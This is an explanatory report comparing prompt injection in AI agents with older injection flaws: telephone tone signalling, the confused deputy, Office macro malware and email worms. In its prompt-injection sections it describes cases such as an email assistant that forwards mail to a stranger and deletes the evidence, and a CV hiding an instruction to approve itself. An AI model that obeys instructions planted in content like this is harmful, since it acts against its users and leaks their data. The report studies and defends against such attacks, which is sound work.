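# Prompt injection in AI agents compared with Office macros, email attachments, SQL injection and cross-site scripting

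## How outside content comes to act as a command

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. An attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the model treats that text as an instruction. The consequences are largest for agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them read outside content and take actions for a user, such as answering email or changing files.

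Older technologies had the same sort of weakness, called an injection flaw, which lets content from an outsider run as an instruction. Office macros are small programs that travel inside documents and spreadsheets, and email attachments can carry programs as well as photographs. SQL injection turns text from a web form into part of a command to a database. Cross-site scripting turns text on a web page into code that runs in visitors' browsers. People kept using macros, attachments, web forms and web pages for years despite these flaws, because the features behind them were useful.

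### Data and instructions

An instruction tells a system what to do, and data is the material it works on. When a visitor types a word into a shop's search box, the word is data and the command to look it up in the catalogue is the instruction. Both are strings of bytes inside a computer, so whether a string acts as an instruction or as data depends on how the receiving program handles it. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, illustrates the confusion with a story about an actor who slipped a wedding vow into a colleague's copy of the script. The colleague spoke the line on set, and nobody could find it in the official text, which raised the question of whether the promise was binding.

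The danger arises when the same channel carries both data and commands. The receiving system can then tell them apart only by what they contain, and whoever writes the data can make it resemble a command.

### Tones on the voice line

The American telephone network worked this way for decades. *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* (Ritchie and Menard, 1978), an overview in AT&T's technical journal, distinguishes the signals that start and end a connection from those that give its destination. On long-distance lines, both kinds travelled as audible tones over the same circuit as the conversation. Callers could also send sound into that circuit through the mouthpiece, so the equipment could not distinguish a caller who produced the right tones from another telephone exchange.

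Callers produced these tones with a "blue box", a small device with push buttons. According to *The great blue box phone frauds* (Flory, 1990), a 2,600-hertz tone signalled to the far end of the line that the call was over and a new one was coming. The caller's local exchange received no such signal and kept the line open, so the network's records showed a free or cheap call while the caller made an expensive one.

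Bell had published the details itself. Its journal listed the control frequencies in 1954 and again in 1960, according to the Computer History Museum's *Telephone "Blue Box"*. In *Phreaking Politics in Modern America*, Bruggeman (2026) also describes a magazine advertisement that compared automatic dialling to playing a tune on a keyboard, and an educational film that included recordings of the tones. Joe Doherty, AT&T's director of corporate security, later admitted in the broadcast *Public Affairs; Phone Phreaks* that this openness had caused the company trouble.

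AT&T first responded by looking for offenders. In *Fun with Dick and Jane*, an article for a Bell System magazine of about 1978, Gum and Oxford report that investigators found the first blue box in 1961 and that Bell Laboratories then built equipment to detect fraudulent calls. In 1976 police arrested 160 users of such devices, and courts convicted 144 of them. These measures did not change the shared channel that made the fraud possible.

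The solution was to move the control signals to a separate data link between switches, where callers couldn't reach them. AT&T put that system into service between Madison and Chicago in May 1976, and a successor called Signaling System 7 became the standard in the 1980s. In a companion article to the 1978 overview, Dahlbom and Ryan describe a much earlier mechanical version that went on trial in 1922 and served 240 lines between New York and Philadelphia through the 1940s. Few other routes had enough lines to justify the expense. Flory says the company rejected separate signalling in the 1950s as too costly and difficult.

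The economics changed with a new generation of electronic switches, which needed faster signalling to be fully useful. Ritchie and Menard list four faults in the old method: it was slow, carried few kinds of signal, suffered interference and cost too much. They mention fraud in only three words, under interference. AT&T had reasons not to dwell on fraud in its own journal, but the emphasis is believable. Connecting a call over several links took 10 to 20 seconds, and the new system was expected to cut that to about two. The lasting fix for a security flaw was largely a by-product of buying better telephone exchanges for other reasons.

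### The same problem in a language model

In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024), the security writer Bruce Schneier compares language models to AT&T's old telephone network, which callers could manipulate by playing control tones into the line. Schneier argues that AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but could not block all such attacks while voice and control shared a line. A language model likewise receives its developer's instructions, its user's request and any outside document as a single stream of text. Developers can block a particular attack once they have seen it, but an attacker can then write another. In one of Schneier's examples, an email assistant receives a message telling it to forward interesting emails to a stranger and delete the evidence, and it does so.

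The programmer Simon Willison coined "prompt injection" in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, according to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026). The paper distinguishes direct prompt injection, in which the attacker is the person typing, from indirect prompt injection, in which the text is in a page, email or file that a third party wrote and the user is the victim. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve it.

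A person would rarely fall for a prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a drive-through customer who orders a burger and also demands the money in the cash drawer. The worker hears both requests through the same speaker but knows to refuse the demand for money.

Schneier's comparison with the telephone network does not extend to the fix. Engineers could separate the voice path from the control path without losing anything, because a telephone switch never needed to know what callers were saying. A language model that answers an email has to let the email shape the answer, which is what the buyer is paying for. Schneier slightly overstates the case in writing that these models "self-modify" on their input, since reading a document changes what the model produces next but not the trained model itself.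 The argument does not depend on that claim. Schneier expected that researchers would one day find a way to separate the data and control paths in language models, but David C thinks there may never be a complete fix.

### The confused deputy

An injected command does little harm unless the system has the power to carry it out. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* is the standard account of that half of the problem. It describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

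Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics and Tymshare kept its billing records. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, the operating system allowed the output to overwrite the billing records.

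A confused deputy is a program that someone can get to use privileges they lack themselves. Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when it was written. It became wrong when Tymshare later added the permission. From then on, the compiler held both the customer's authority and its own, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file.

Tymshare tried to fix the problem by adding clauses to its rule for when a program could open a file. The rule grew to contain fourteen "and"s and "or"s, and each new clause either opened a security hole or broke a legitimate program. Engineers then let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The customer gives the compiler a token for the output file, and the compiler holds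 its own token for the statistics file. A customer without a token for the billing file cannot make the compiler write to it.

In Hardy's story, the customer supplied a file name where the compiler expected one, so no instruction was injected. The damage came entirely from the customer's use of the compiler's authority. An agent can be subject to both injection and misused authority at once, when a stranger's email supplies the command and the owner's mailbox access gives the agent the power to carry it out. Designers can therefore work on keeping content from becoming a command or on limiting what a command can do once it gets through.

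### Four kinds of response

Makers have answered injection flaws in four ways.

- **Warning the user.** The product asks before it runs the content. This keeps the feature intact and hands the decision to someone who usually wants to get on with the job and has little means of judging the risk.
- **Filtering.** A filter tries to recognise bad content and stop it, and so fails on content it does not recognise. David C is wary of filters that look for known attack phrases in prompts, since an attacker can reword a sentence without limit.
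- **A structural fix.** This is a change to the system's design that removes the path from content to command, or removes what the command could do, whatever the content says. AT&T's separate signalling link did the first. For databases the equivalent is the parameterised query, which fixes the structure of the command before the user's values arrive. Hardy's capabilities do the second.
- **Changing the default.** The default is the behaviour a product has when nobody changes its settings. A safe option that users must find and switch on protects only the users who look for it.

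Changing a default can put any of the other three into effect, so a fix may not protect most people until long after it becomes available. AT&T's prosecutions are not on the list because they made fraud riskier for the caller but left the equipment as open to it as before.

### Measuring how long containment took

Comparing flaws from different decades requires the same milestones for each, so this report uses five dates. The telephone case shows how they work and how untidy they can be.

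| Milestone | Telephone signalling |
|---|---|
| First public description | 1954, when Bell's journal listed the tones |
| First mass harm | Early 1960s, when Gum and Oxford place the growth of electronic toll theft |
| Structural fix available | 1976 for the modern system; the 1920s for a mechanical version that suited few routes |
| Fix on by default in the main products | About 1985, by which time Ritchie and Menard expected it to cover 80 percent of lines between long-distance exchanges |
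| Measured decline | No firm date |

The last row is blank because the starting level of losses is too uncertain for anyone to date a fall from it with confidence. Gum and Oxford put provable losses from electronic devices at about $1 million a year and add that the true figure may be many times greater.

A flaw is contained once it has reached both the fourth and fifth milestones: the fix is on by default in the main products, and a measured decline in attacks or exposure has followed. Some systems may still have the flaw. Telephone World's *Wawina, MN Telephone Sounds* records that a Minnesota company with fewer than 40 customers used the 2,600-hertz tone until 15 June 2006, thirty years after the separate link entered service. By then the tone was a curiosity for hobbyists. Some old equipment nearly always remains in use, so if containment required replacing all of it, every flaw would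 look permanent.

How fast the telephone network seems to have changed can also depend on the dates chosen. In NANOG's *Moving quickly in network design*, a thread on a mailing list for network engineers, one participant quotes the law scholar Jonathan Zittrain as saying that telephone companies were able to change their network quickly once hackers had found the flaw, and replies that the conversion took more than 30 years. The table supports both claims. The public network's exposure, measured from the first published tones to the forecast for 1985, comes to 31 years. Counting from the first modern link to the same forecast gives nine years, which shows how fast a company can move after it has decided to pay.

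### What it means to accept a flaw

Accepting a flaw for the sake of utility means knowing about it and keeping the feature anyway. The maker or buyer may judge that removing the feature would be worse than the expected harm, or may keep it because the harm falls on other people.

In an interview for The Verge's *Their only crime was curiosity* (2013), the historian Phil Lapsley describes a secret AT&T programme, begun in 1962, that monitored calls to find out how common telephone fraud was. The company wanted to know whether it was worth "spending a billion dollars to fix the network" or whether only a handful of people knew how to commit it. A billion dollars is a round number, but with provable losses of $1 million a year, AT&T would have needed a thousand years to recover it. Even if the real losses were ten times higher, rebuilding the network to stop fraud alone made little financial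 sense.

That sum leaves out how much the losses could grow. The 1978 newspaper report *Captain Crunch's secrets, or beating the phone system* says AT&T feared they would reach hundreds of millions of dollars without constant policing. Expected harm should be measured by what the flaw would cost if more people learned to use it, which is much harder to estimate than last year's losses. An unnamed blue-box enthusiast also disputed that AT&T had to choose between policing and a new network, telling the same Bell System magazine that the company already had equipment that could disable at least 95 percent of the boxes for less than it spent on security staff. The enthusiast had an obvious grievance and gave no figures to support the claim.

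Gum and Oxford say openly that the company passed the cost of fraud on to its customers. A business that can do this has less reason to hurry than one that bears the loss itself. A maker that accepted a flaw after weighing the cost of a fix against the harm can be persuaded to act by a cheaper fix or a larger loss, as AT&T was by the new electronic switches. But if the harm falls on others, a cheaper fix may change little until customers, courts or regulators push the cost back onto the maker.

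## Office macros: from the first Word virus to blocking by default

A macro is a stored series of commands that performs a task inside an application, such as laying out a report or running the same calculation on each month's sales. According to *Macro Viruses* (Muttik, 1999), users could make one by recording their keystrokes or by writing it in a macro language, and by the late 1990s those languages had become as complex as general-purpose programming languages. Microsoft Office's macro language is Visual Basic for Applications (VBA). A VBA macro can open, change and save files as well as add up columns.

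Macros let businesses have custom software without paying someone else to write it. A macro is stored inside the file, so a colleague who receives the spreadsheet has nothing to install. Microsoft's guide for administrators, *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, mentions business applications that regularly send out reports containing macros, finance departments that need macro files from shared online folders, and outside suppliers who provide macros in Office files. An attacker could also put a program in a document and send it to anyone willing to open it.

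In the 1990s, a macro could run without the recipient starting it. Ducklin (2022) explains in *That didn't last!* that Word ran a macro with a certain reserved name every time someone opened the document, and ran others when the user chose an ordinary menu command such as save or print. A macro could also copy itself into the global template, a central file whose macros were always active. From there it could enter each clean document the user opened, and before long every file the user sent out carried the virus. Hidden instructions can now copy themselves between Word documents in a similar way through Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

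A document ending in ".doc" could contain only text or also macros. Word 6 and Word 7 checked a single bit inside the file to determine whether to look for macros, and Muttik notes that this bit had no connection to the file's extension.

### Warnings before the first outbreak

Researchers had described the danger years earlier. Spafford, Heaphy and Ferbrache wrote in *A Computer Virus Primer* (1989) that a virus could not spread through pure data, because a computer does not execute it. They noted an exception that later applied to Word macros: an application may interpret some files, such as spreadsheet input, as commands, and a data file may hold hidden code that runs when an application uses it. According to O’Reilly's *Macro Viruses*, a chapter from a book on malicious code, Fred Cohen and Ralf Burger also discussed macro viruses in the 1980s, and Harold Highland wrote a security paper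 on them in 1989.

These warnings led to little action because no outbreak followed. The antivirus industry knew such viruses were possible and, according to O'Reilly, could not understand why none had taken off in the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 or the word processor WordPerfect. Muttik's explanation for Lotus is that its simple macro language could reach files only through the program's menus, so victims would have seen the infection happen on screen. Lotus therefore had the injection flaw, but its macro language was too limited for an injected command to work unseen, a limit that Microsoft's macro languages removed.

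In December 1994 the researcher Joel McNamara wrote two demonstration viruses, one for Word and one for Excel, under the name DMV (Document Macro Virus). O'Reilly dates the release of the first Office macro virus to that month. But Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022) says McNamara kept the work secret and published it only after someone else had released a similar virus. If so, Microsoft's customers saw no public demonstration before the first outbreak.

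### Concept

A virus called Winword.concept spread through Word documents in the summer of 1995. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95*, published 13 days after Windows 95 launched, reported that the virus made documents hard to save. Until then, people could catch a virus only from a program or an infected disk. Sarah Gordon, an analyst at an antivirus company, told the newspaper that reading email had never been enough to infect anyone, but that a message with a Word document attached was now suspect.

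Microsoft had helped to spread Concept by sending hardware manufacturers a CD for testing Windows 95 that contained the virus. Michael Hebert, a Microsoft product manager, called the virus "a wake-up call" and pointed out that many other applications could have the same problem. Microsoft also said that fewer than 0.5 percent of the Word users calling for help were reporting the virus, and it promised software that week to fix the problem, at least temporarily. Ducklin remembers the company as less candid, avoiding the word "virus" and calling Concept a "prank macro".

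Concept did little damage, but by late 1997 it reportedly accounted for half of all virus infections, according to Check Point Research. Other people wrote macro viruses too, and Muttik counted about 5,000 of them by September 1999.

Surveys of the time found that macro viruses, which had hardly existed five years earlier, were now the most common kind of virus. Virus Bulletin (1999), a trade journal, collected 1,891 virus incidents for August of that year and attributed 86 percent of them to macro viruses, 12.4 percent to viruses in program files and 1.6 percent to viruses in the start-up sector of a disk. One macro virus, ColdApe, made up nearly half the total, but without it macro viruses would still have accounted for about 73 percent. Melissa, the macro virus that had mailed itself around the world that spring, made up under 3 percent. O'Reilly reports that macro viruses caused over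 half of infections in a typical month and 85 percent of those that the US Department of Energy tracked. The surveys measured different things, and all their figures count reports, so they depend on who noticed a virus and reported it.

### Fifteen years of defences

Antivirus companies responded first, by scanning documents as well as programs. This filter took a lot of computing time on the computers of the day. Scanners had saved time by checking only files with certain extensions. In a letter in the October 1999 issue of Virus Bulletin, an anonymous reader in the United States argued that the only proper solution was to identify the type of every file on the disk, and that the first company to do so would lose customers because its product would be slower. Meanwhile, virus writers began to encrypt their macros to make them harder to detect. According to the same issue, the first encrypted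 VBA virus appeared in December 1998.

Microsoft introduced its own protections one at a time. Office 97 warned users when they opened a file containing macros and let them choose whether to run the macros. The program checked whether the file had a storage compartment for macros, and Muttik notes that the warning could appear even if the compartment was empty. Clean files could therefore trigger the same warning as infected ones.

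Office 2000 added security levels and signed macros. A digital signature identifies a macro's publisher and shows that nobody has altered the macro since it was signed. At the high level, Office ran macros signed by publishers the user had accepted and disabled unsigned ones without offering a choice. This could have stopped most macro viruses, but it required every business to sign the macros its own staff had written. Many evidently never did, since Ducklin was still advising companies in 2022 to send their users fewer unsigned macros. A signature also doesn't show that the code is safe. Once a publisher's certificate is trusted on a computer, Office runs every macro validly signed with it.

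Microsoft also made it harder for macros to copy themselves out of the template into clean files. Ducklin credits this with helping to end the self-spreading macro virus, but a criminal could still prepare a malicious document by hand and send it to each victim. In 2007 Office introduced separate formats for files that can hold macros, such as Word's ".docm", and files that cannot, such as ".docx". Users and mail systems could now tell from a file's name whether it might contain macros, which the old template bit had never let them do. But Office continued to open the older formats, and Microsoft's guide still lists old-style templates, along with the new ones, among the files that can contain macros.

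In 2010, Office added Protected View, which opened files from the internet as read-only under a yellow bar. To run a macro, a user had to click one button to allow editing and another to enable the content.

By then macro malware had been rare for most of a decade, and Microsoft's defences were only part of the reason. Trend Micro's *20 Years of Macro Malware* describes a quiet period from 2000 to 2005, then a brief return in 2006, with nearly 19,000 detections in April and 22,000 in September. The company attributed those peaks to tax returns and annual budgets, which increase the use of Office. Check Point Research attributes the decline to virus writing turning from a hobby into a business, because VBA lacked the functions that criminals needed to record keystrokes or intercept banking traffic. Office still let an outsider's macro run after a click, so attacks could return once attackers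 found a new use for macros. Anyone measuring macro attacks in 2005 would have seen a steep and lasting decline and might have missed that risk.

### Why the "enable" button failed

In their new use, macros fetched a more capable program from the attacker's server and started it, so they did not have to steal anything themselves. Check Point Research dates the first signs of this to the early 2010s and connects them to users' improved habits. People had been warned so often not to run programs that arrived by email that criminals found those programs harder to use and went back to documents. This is displacement, a shift by attackers from a blocked route to another one. Attackers would move away from macros only much later. In 2014 the banking malware ZeuS and Dridex both spread through Word macros, according to Trend Micro, and by 2015 other groups were using macros against chosen targets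 in Israel and Europe.

The warning was the only obstacle for attackers, and they got past it by persuading the reader to click the button. The malicious document opened on an official-looking picture that said this was necessary to see the contents. Ducklin recalls that some included an arrow pointing to the button. Check Point Research reports that tens of thousands of users complied, and calls their willingness to click "CVE-0", a mock entry in the numbering system for software flaws.

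The design of the warning made this easy. Office warned users that the file might be dangerous but didn't show whether it was. The only other information on the screen came from the document, which the attacker had written. A person who expected an invoice or feared a court summons had a strong reason to believe what it said. People whose jobs involved macros had also learned to click the button to get their work done, because harmless spreadsheets triggered the same warning.

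In 2015, Information Security Buzz published an account from Proofpoint, an email security company, which was seeing dozens of new or modified malicious macros a day and knew of at least four or five established sellers. The documents for a campaign cost between nothing and $1,000. Proofpoint also noted that these attacks exploited no software vulnerability, so there was nothing to patch. Microsoft could still have changed the product, however, because it had chosen to let users enable macros with one click.

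Filters did not solve the problem either. From early 2015, Check Point Research ran a project that read the text in the pictures, looking for the familiar request to enable something. It found hundreds of thousands of malicious documents, many of them missed by every antivirus engine on a widely used comparison service. Attackers then distorted the pictures so that the software misread the text but people could still read it. The researchers responded by cleaning up the images and accepting near-misses in spelling, which helped considerably, but their method still protected only those who had bought it. They give the example of a 17-year-old with a free antivirus program and no security department, and conclude that only the maker of Office or Windows could protect all such users.

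By 2016, Microsoft had most of what it needed to block macros by default. *In the Beginning was the Word* (Martin, 2016) reported that in March of that year Microsoft responded to the return of macro malware with a new setting in Office 2016. Administrators could use it to block macros in files from the internet, and employees could not click past the block. Customers' main request was a version for Office 2013, according to Microsoft (2016), which supplied it by September. Sophos' *At last Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default* notes that the setting was off unless an administrator turned it on. Home users had no administrator to do this. Microsoft did block macros by default on Windows 10 S, a restricted edition, according to its *Block suspicious macros in Office on Windows 10 S*. On ordinary Windows computers, the button for enabling macros stayed for six years after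 the administrator setting arrived.

### How Office decides whether to block

The 2022 change depends on the Mark of the Web, a label that Windows attaches to a file to record that it came from the internet. When a browser downloads a file or a user saves an email attachment, Windows stores the number of its source zone with the file: 0 for the user's own computer, 1 for the local network, 2 for trusted sites, 3 for the internet and 4 for restricted sites. By default, Windows marks only files from zones 3 and 4.

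When someone opens a marked document that contains macros, current versions of Office go through a series of checks in order:

1. If the file is in a Trusted Location, a folder that the user or an administrator has exempted, the macros run.
2. If the macros have a digital signature from a publisher the computer trusts, they run.
3. If an administrator has set a policy, Office follows it.
4. If the user enabled this file's macros before the change, they run.
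5. In all other cases Office blocks them.

Only the last step was new. Previously, Office would have applied the user's own macro settings, which by default disabled the macros and displayed a bar with a button to enable them. The new bar replaces that button with one to learn more. To enable the macros, a user has to save the file, open its properties and tick a box to unblock it, which removes the mark.

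Office does not examine what the macro does at any point in this sequence. The new rule treats all macros from the internet alike, so an attacker gains nothing by rewriting one to get past a filter. This is close to a structural fix, although anyone willing to take the extra steps can still let a document run its macros.

The rule depends on the mark, which files lack in several ordinary situations. Windows can store the mark only on drives that use its NTFS file system, so files on drives in the older FAT32 format have none. Files synchronised through OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service, have no mark either. Microsoft also told a customer that Office does not apply the default block to files labelled as coming from a trusted site. These exceptions keep the feature usable inside a company, but each requires someone to control who can put files in the exempt location.

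### Announcement, rollback and return

Microsoft announced the new default on 7 February 2022 in a blog post, Kellie_msft's *Helping users stay safe* (2022). It had announced a similar change for XL4 macros, an older kind specific to Excel, in October 2021. In a passage that Thurrott quotes, Microsoft explained the February change by conceding what its critics had said for years, that after seeing the warning "users could still decide to enable the macros by clicking a button".

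Microsoft began rolling out the block to customers on a preview version of Office on 12 April. It withdrew the block in early July, as the change was reaching ordinary subscribers. Its brief explanation, quoted in *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* (Endicott, 2022), mentioned only feedback and promised improvements. The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* (2022) reports that some clients had complained, and that security experts then complained about the withdrawal. Microsoft announced on 20 July that it was resuming the rollout, and the block returned to the main subscription version on 27 July.

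Microsoft never said what the customers had objected to. Ducklin thinks many companies relied on macros from risky sources and were not ready to change the way they worked. Microsoft's next steps suggest a narrower problem as well. When it resumed blocking, it said it had rewritten its instructions to make the options clearer. Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminals pivot away from macros as Microsoft changes bite* (2022) quotes its examples of files on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, and on a network drive. Office can treat a company's own network drive as part of the internet if staff reach it by its IP address, so some of the complaints may have come from businesses that had lost access to macros they had written themselves. In either case, the customers who objected were those for whom macros were most valuable, and they stopped the fix for about three weeks.

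Large organisations on Microsoft's slowest schedule for new features did not receive the block until 10 January 2023. Microsoft extended it to Publisher, its desktop publishing program, in February 2023 and to Project, its planning program, in August 2024. The block does not apply to Office on Macs, phones or the web.

### What attackers did next

The best early evidence comes from Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022). Proofpoint counted email campaigns, which it defined as sets of malicious messages that its researchers had analysed by hand and placed in context. The use of VBA and XL4 macros fell by about 66 percent between October 2021 and June 2022, while campaigns with container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175 percent. A container file holds other files, as a ZIP archive or ISO disk image does, and a shortcut is a small file that opens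 something else when clicked.

Computer Weekly gives the approximate numbers of campaigns behind the percentages.

| Attachment | October 2021 | June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with VBA macros | just under 70 | just over 21 |
| Container files | about 70 | close to 200 |
| Windows shortcuts | fewer than 10 | just over 70 |

Some of the percentages can mislead because the numbers are small. For example, the 1,675 percent rise that Proofpoint reports in shortcut campaigns is an increase from 4 to 71. The rows also overlap, because attackers often put a shortcut or a macro document inside a container.

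Proofpoint counts each campaign once, whether it consists of a few hundred messages or several million, and the count does not measure how many computers the attackers infected. The company sees only its own customers' email and chooses which threats to analyse. It warns that one large criminal group can move its figures. Use of XL4 macros jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware was especially active that month, and Emotet's activity dropped in April. Part of any fall between two chosen months could come from such changes. Proofpoint was still confident that it was seeing one of the largest shifts in email attacks in recent history.

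The timing suggests that the block alone did not cause the decline. It began in October 2021, six months before even preview customers had the VBA block, and the counting ended in June 2022, before Microsoft's July withdrawal and return. Proofpoint's Sherrod DeGrippo told Computer Weekly that attackers started looking for ways around the block when Microsoft announced it, and that the July confusion made no notable difference. This is plausible, because a criminal group that expects its main method to stop working has good reason to practise another while the old one still works. If so, the credible announcement itself helped reduce the attacks, although the effect probably would not have lasted long if Microsoft had failed to follow through.

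Attackers used containers because of a gap in the Mark of the Web. Windows marked a container that arrived from the internet, but the document inside did not inherit the mark, so Office showed the old warning with its button. Attackers could also use the container to deliver a shortcut or a program instead of an Office document.

Microsoft closed part of the gap in November 2022, and prominent criminal groups' use of ISO files "declined significantly", as CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft’s decision to block macros* (2023) reports from Proofpoint's next study. That study covered January 2021 to March 2023, so its results depend less on the choice of starting month. Macros barely appeared in the campaigns Proofpoint tracked in 2023. By then the block was on by default in all the subscription schedules for Word and Excel, so macros had met both conditions for containment,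 more than 27 years after Concept.

Attackers switched to other methods. CyberScoop describes a group called TA570 that used macros almost exclusively before the default changed, and afterwards tried as many as six different attack sequences in a single month. The use of shortcut files peaked in June and September 2022. HTML smuggling, which hides a malicious file inside a web page attached to an email, rose sharply between June and October and again in February 2023, while PDF attachments became more common from December. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* adds that when one group adopted a new technique, others often copied it within weeks or months.

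Check Point Research had considered this possibility in February 2022, a week after Microsoft's announcement. It thought a bypass that cost money might drive out the least skilled criminals, for whom a few hundred dollars a year would matter. This was its reply to the argument that defences are pointless because every one gets bypassed. Proofpoint's study cannot settle whether criminals were driven out this way, because it follows groups that stayed active and contains little information about anyone who gave up. It does show that the block made attacks harder for those who remained. According to Computer Weekly's *MS macro-blocking has forced cyber criminals to innovate* (2023), no reliable and consistent replacement for macros had emerged a year after the block. The article adds that defenders' work also became harder, since they had to recognise new techniques much faster.

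### Whether the decline lasted

Software from HP Wolf Security, the computer maker's security division, opens risky files in isolation on customers' computers and records the malicious ones, including those that earlier defences missed. BetaNews' *Archive files overtake Office docs as a malware delivery method* reports that in HP's results for July to September 2022, archives overtook Office files for the first time in three years, delivering 44 percent of malware compared with 32 percent. In HP Wolf Security's *Threat Insights Report* (2026), Word-type documents made up 7 percent of threats from January to March 2026, spreadsheets 4 percent and executable programs 39 percent. Archives made up 38 percent, according to Pipeline.

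The Office share has dropped from about a third to about a ninth. HP's categories may have changed between the two reports, and the share can fall just because other categories grow. The figures also cover all malicious Office files, including those without macros. But HP used a different method from Proofpoint and measured a different point in the attack, and both companies' figures fell.

Microsoft's data suggest that attackers who use email have largely stopped trying to run code through attachments. In Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026), traditional malware made up only 4 to 6 percent of attacks with a malicious payload each month. The rest tried to steal passwords, usually by leading the victim to a fake sign-in page or displaying one on the victim's own computer. Word documents still made up 9 percent of the malicious files, and many carried a QR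 code for the victim to scan. Blocking macros doesn't stop these files, because a QR code needs no macro. It is hard to say how much of this shift Microsoft's block caused, because stolen passwords also became more useful as companies moved their work online.

Macro attacks persist where the conditions that allowed them remain. HP Wolf Security's *Threat Insights Report* (2025) called macro malware an active threat in badly configured systems and described fake purchase orders sent to Chinese-speaking organisations. In early 2026 HP Wolf Security found a Spanish-language campaign, mainly in Central America, that closely resembled macro attacks from 2015. It used Excel files with a blurred bank statement in the background and a request to enable the content.

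Attackers have also begun making the request outside Office. HP's 2026 report describes campaigns, known as ClickFix, in which a fake website shows visitors what looks like a routine check that they are human and persuades them to run a command on their own computers. Running the command replaces clicking the "enable" button, and Office can't block it because no Office document is involved.

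## Email attachments: worms and blocking by file type

Concept and the other early macro viruses spread only when one person sent an infected document to another. In March 1999 a Word macro virus called Melissa began mailing itself, and within a weekend it had reached more than 100,000 computers. Many others followed over the next five years, most of them worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer over a network. Melissa combined two features of ordinary office software, both working as designed.

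### Two useful features

The first feature was that an attachment could be a program. When someone double-clicks a file, the extension at the end of its name determines what Windows does with it. Windows opens a photograph in a picture viewer, but it runs a file ending in ".vbs" as a script. Windows also hid extensions by default, so many people could not see which kind of file they had. Microsoft's *Attachment Security, Part Deux*, a 2004 blog post by a former tester of attachments in Outlook, calls this a design flaw. The post also points out that a person had to open an attachment, contrary to the common belief that Outlook, Microsoft's mail program, opened attachments by itself.

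The second feature let other programs look up contacts, write messages and send them through Outlook. Handheld organisers used it to keep their address lists up to date, and companies used it to build their own tools on top of Outlook. Outlook did not ask the user for permission first, which made it a confused deputy. A script that arrived by email could use the victim's address book and account, so the next victims received the worm from someone they knew.

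The same combination had appeared in 1987. *Merry christma* (Capek, Chess and colleagues, 2003) describes a worm disguised as a holiday greeting that spread by email through corporate and university mainframes, mailing itself to each victim's contacts and clogging networks worldwide.

### Melissa and ILOVEYOU

The best early measurements come from the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. According to its report *Information Security* (1999), the Melissa virus arrived in a Word document and emailed copies of it to the first 50 addresses in each of the victim's Outlook address books. If an address was a mailing list, everyone on it received a copy. The first confirmed reports came on Friday 26 March, and by Monday the virus had reached more than 300 organisations. One site received 32,000 copies in 45 minutes.

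Melissa did harm by overloading mail servers. It could also send out confidential documents, but GAO knew of no leaks of sensitive government data and had no figures for lost work. The Department of Energy judged the risk of damage low, partly because Word could warn users about the macro before it ran, but the virus still spread widely within the department.

Microsoft first responded with another warning. Microsoft's *The history of attachment security in Outlook, part 1*, by the same former tester, explains that the company acted after two worms, Melissa and Explore.Zip. Explore.Zip replied to messages already in the victim's inbox, and advice to distrust strangers did not help against a reply from a colleague. Microsoft released a patch that displayed a message when someone opened a risky type of attachment, hoping the person would think twice. The next big worm then reached Microsoft's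 own staff. The tester saved every copy that arrived, checked each sender's version of Outlook, and found that many of the senders had the patch.

The ILOVEYOU worm began spreading in Asia on 4 May 2000. Its attachment was a script whose name ended in ".TXT.VBS", so it looked like a text file on computers that hid file extensions. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Brock, 2000), GAO's testimony to a Senate subcommittee two weeks later, compares the worm with Melissa. ILOVEYOU spread faster than Melissa partly because it came out on a working day.

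| | Melissa | ILOVEYOU |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients per victim | First 50 addresses in each address book | Every address in every address book |
| Early spread | Over 100,000 computers in a weekend | Reports involving over 420,000 internet hosts by 6 p.m. on the first day |
| Messages received by the Veterans Health Administration | 750,000 | 7,000,000 by 10 May |

Of the 20 federal agencies GAO contacted, 13 had widespread infections. The other seven avoided them largely because they used mail software other than Outlook. Twenty agencies is a small sample, but the comparison suggests that the script's reliance on Outlook to send itself on mattered a great deal, since staff at any agency could have been curious about a love letter.

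Most agencies lost email for a day or less. The Department of Health and Human Services, which received about 3 million of the messages, did not fully restore its email until 9 May. Recovery at the Department of Labor took more than 2,800 hours of staff and contractor time, and the worm damaged at least 1,000 files at NASA. Nobody had measured the worldwide losses. Estimates of the cost ran from $100 million to more than $10 billion, and Brock declined to endorse any of them.

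At least 14 versions of the worm appeared, and some got through filters that agencies had set up against the original. Some agencies that blocked messages containing the worm's name also blocked the alerts telling them how to deal with it. The Department of Agriculture could not get its antivirus update until after 1 p.m. on the day of the outbreak, partly because all the supplier's other customers wanted it too.

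User training worked better than the story of Microsoft's staff suggests. Brock reports that the Departments of Commerce and Justice and part of the Treasury received many infected messages, but few people there opened the attachment. But training had to work on nearly everyone, because each person who opened the attachment could spread the worm to an entire address book.

### Why Microsoft had held back

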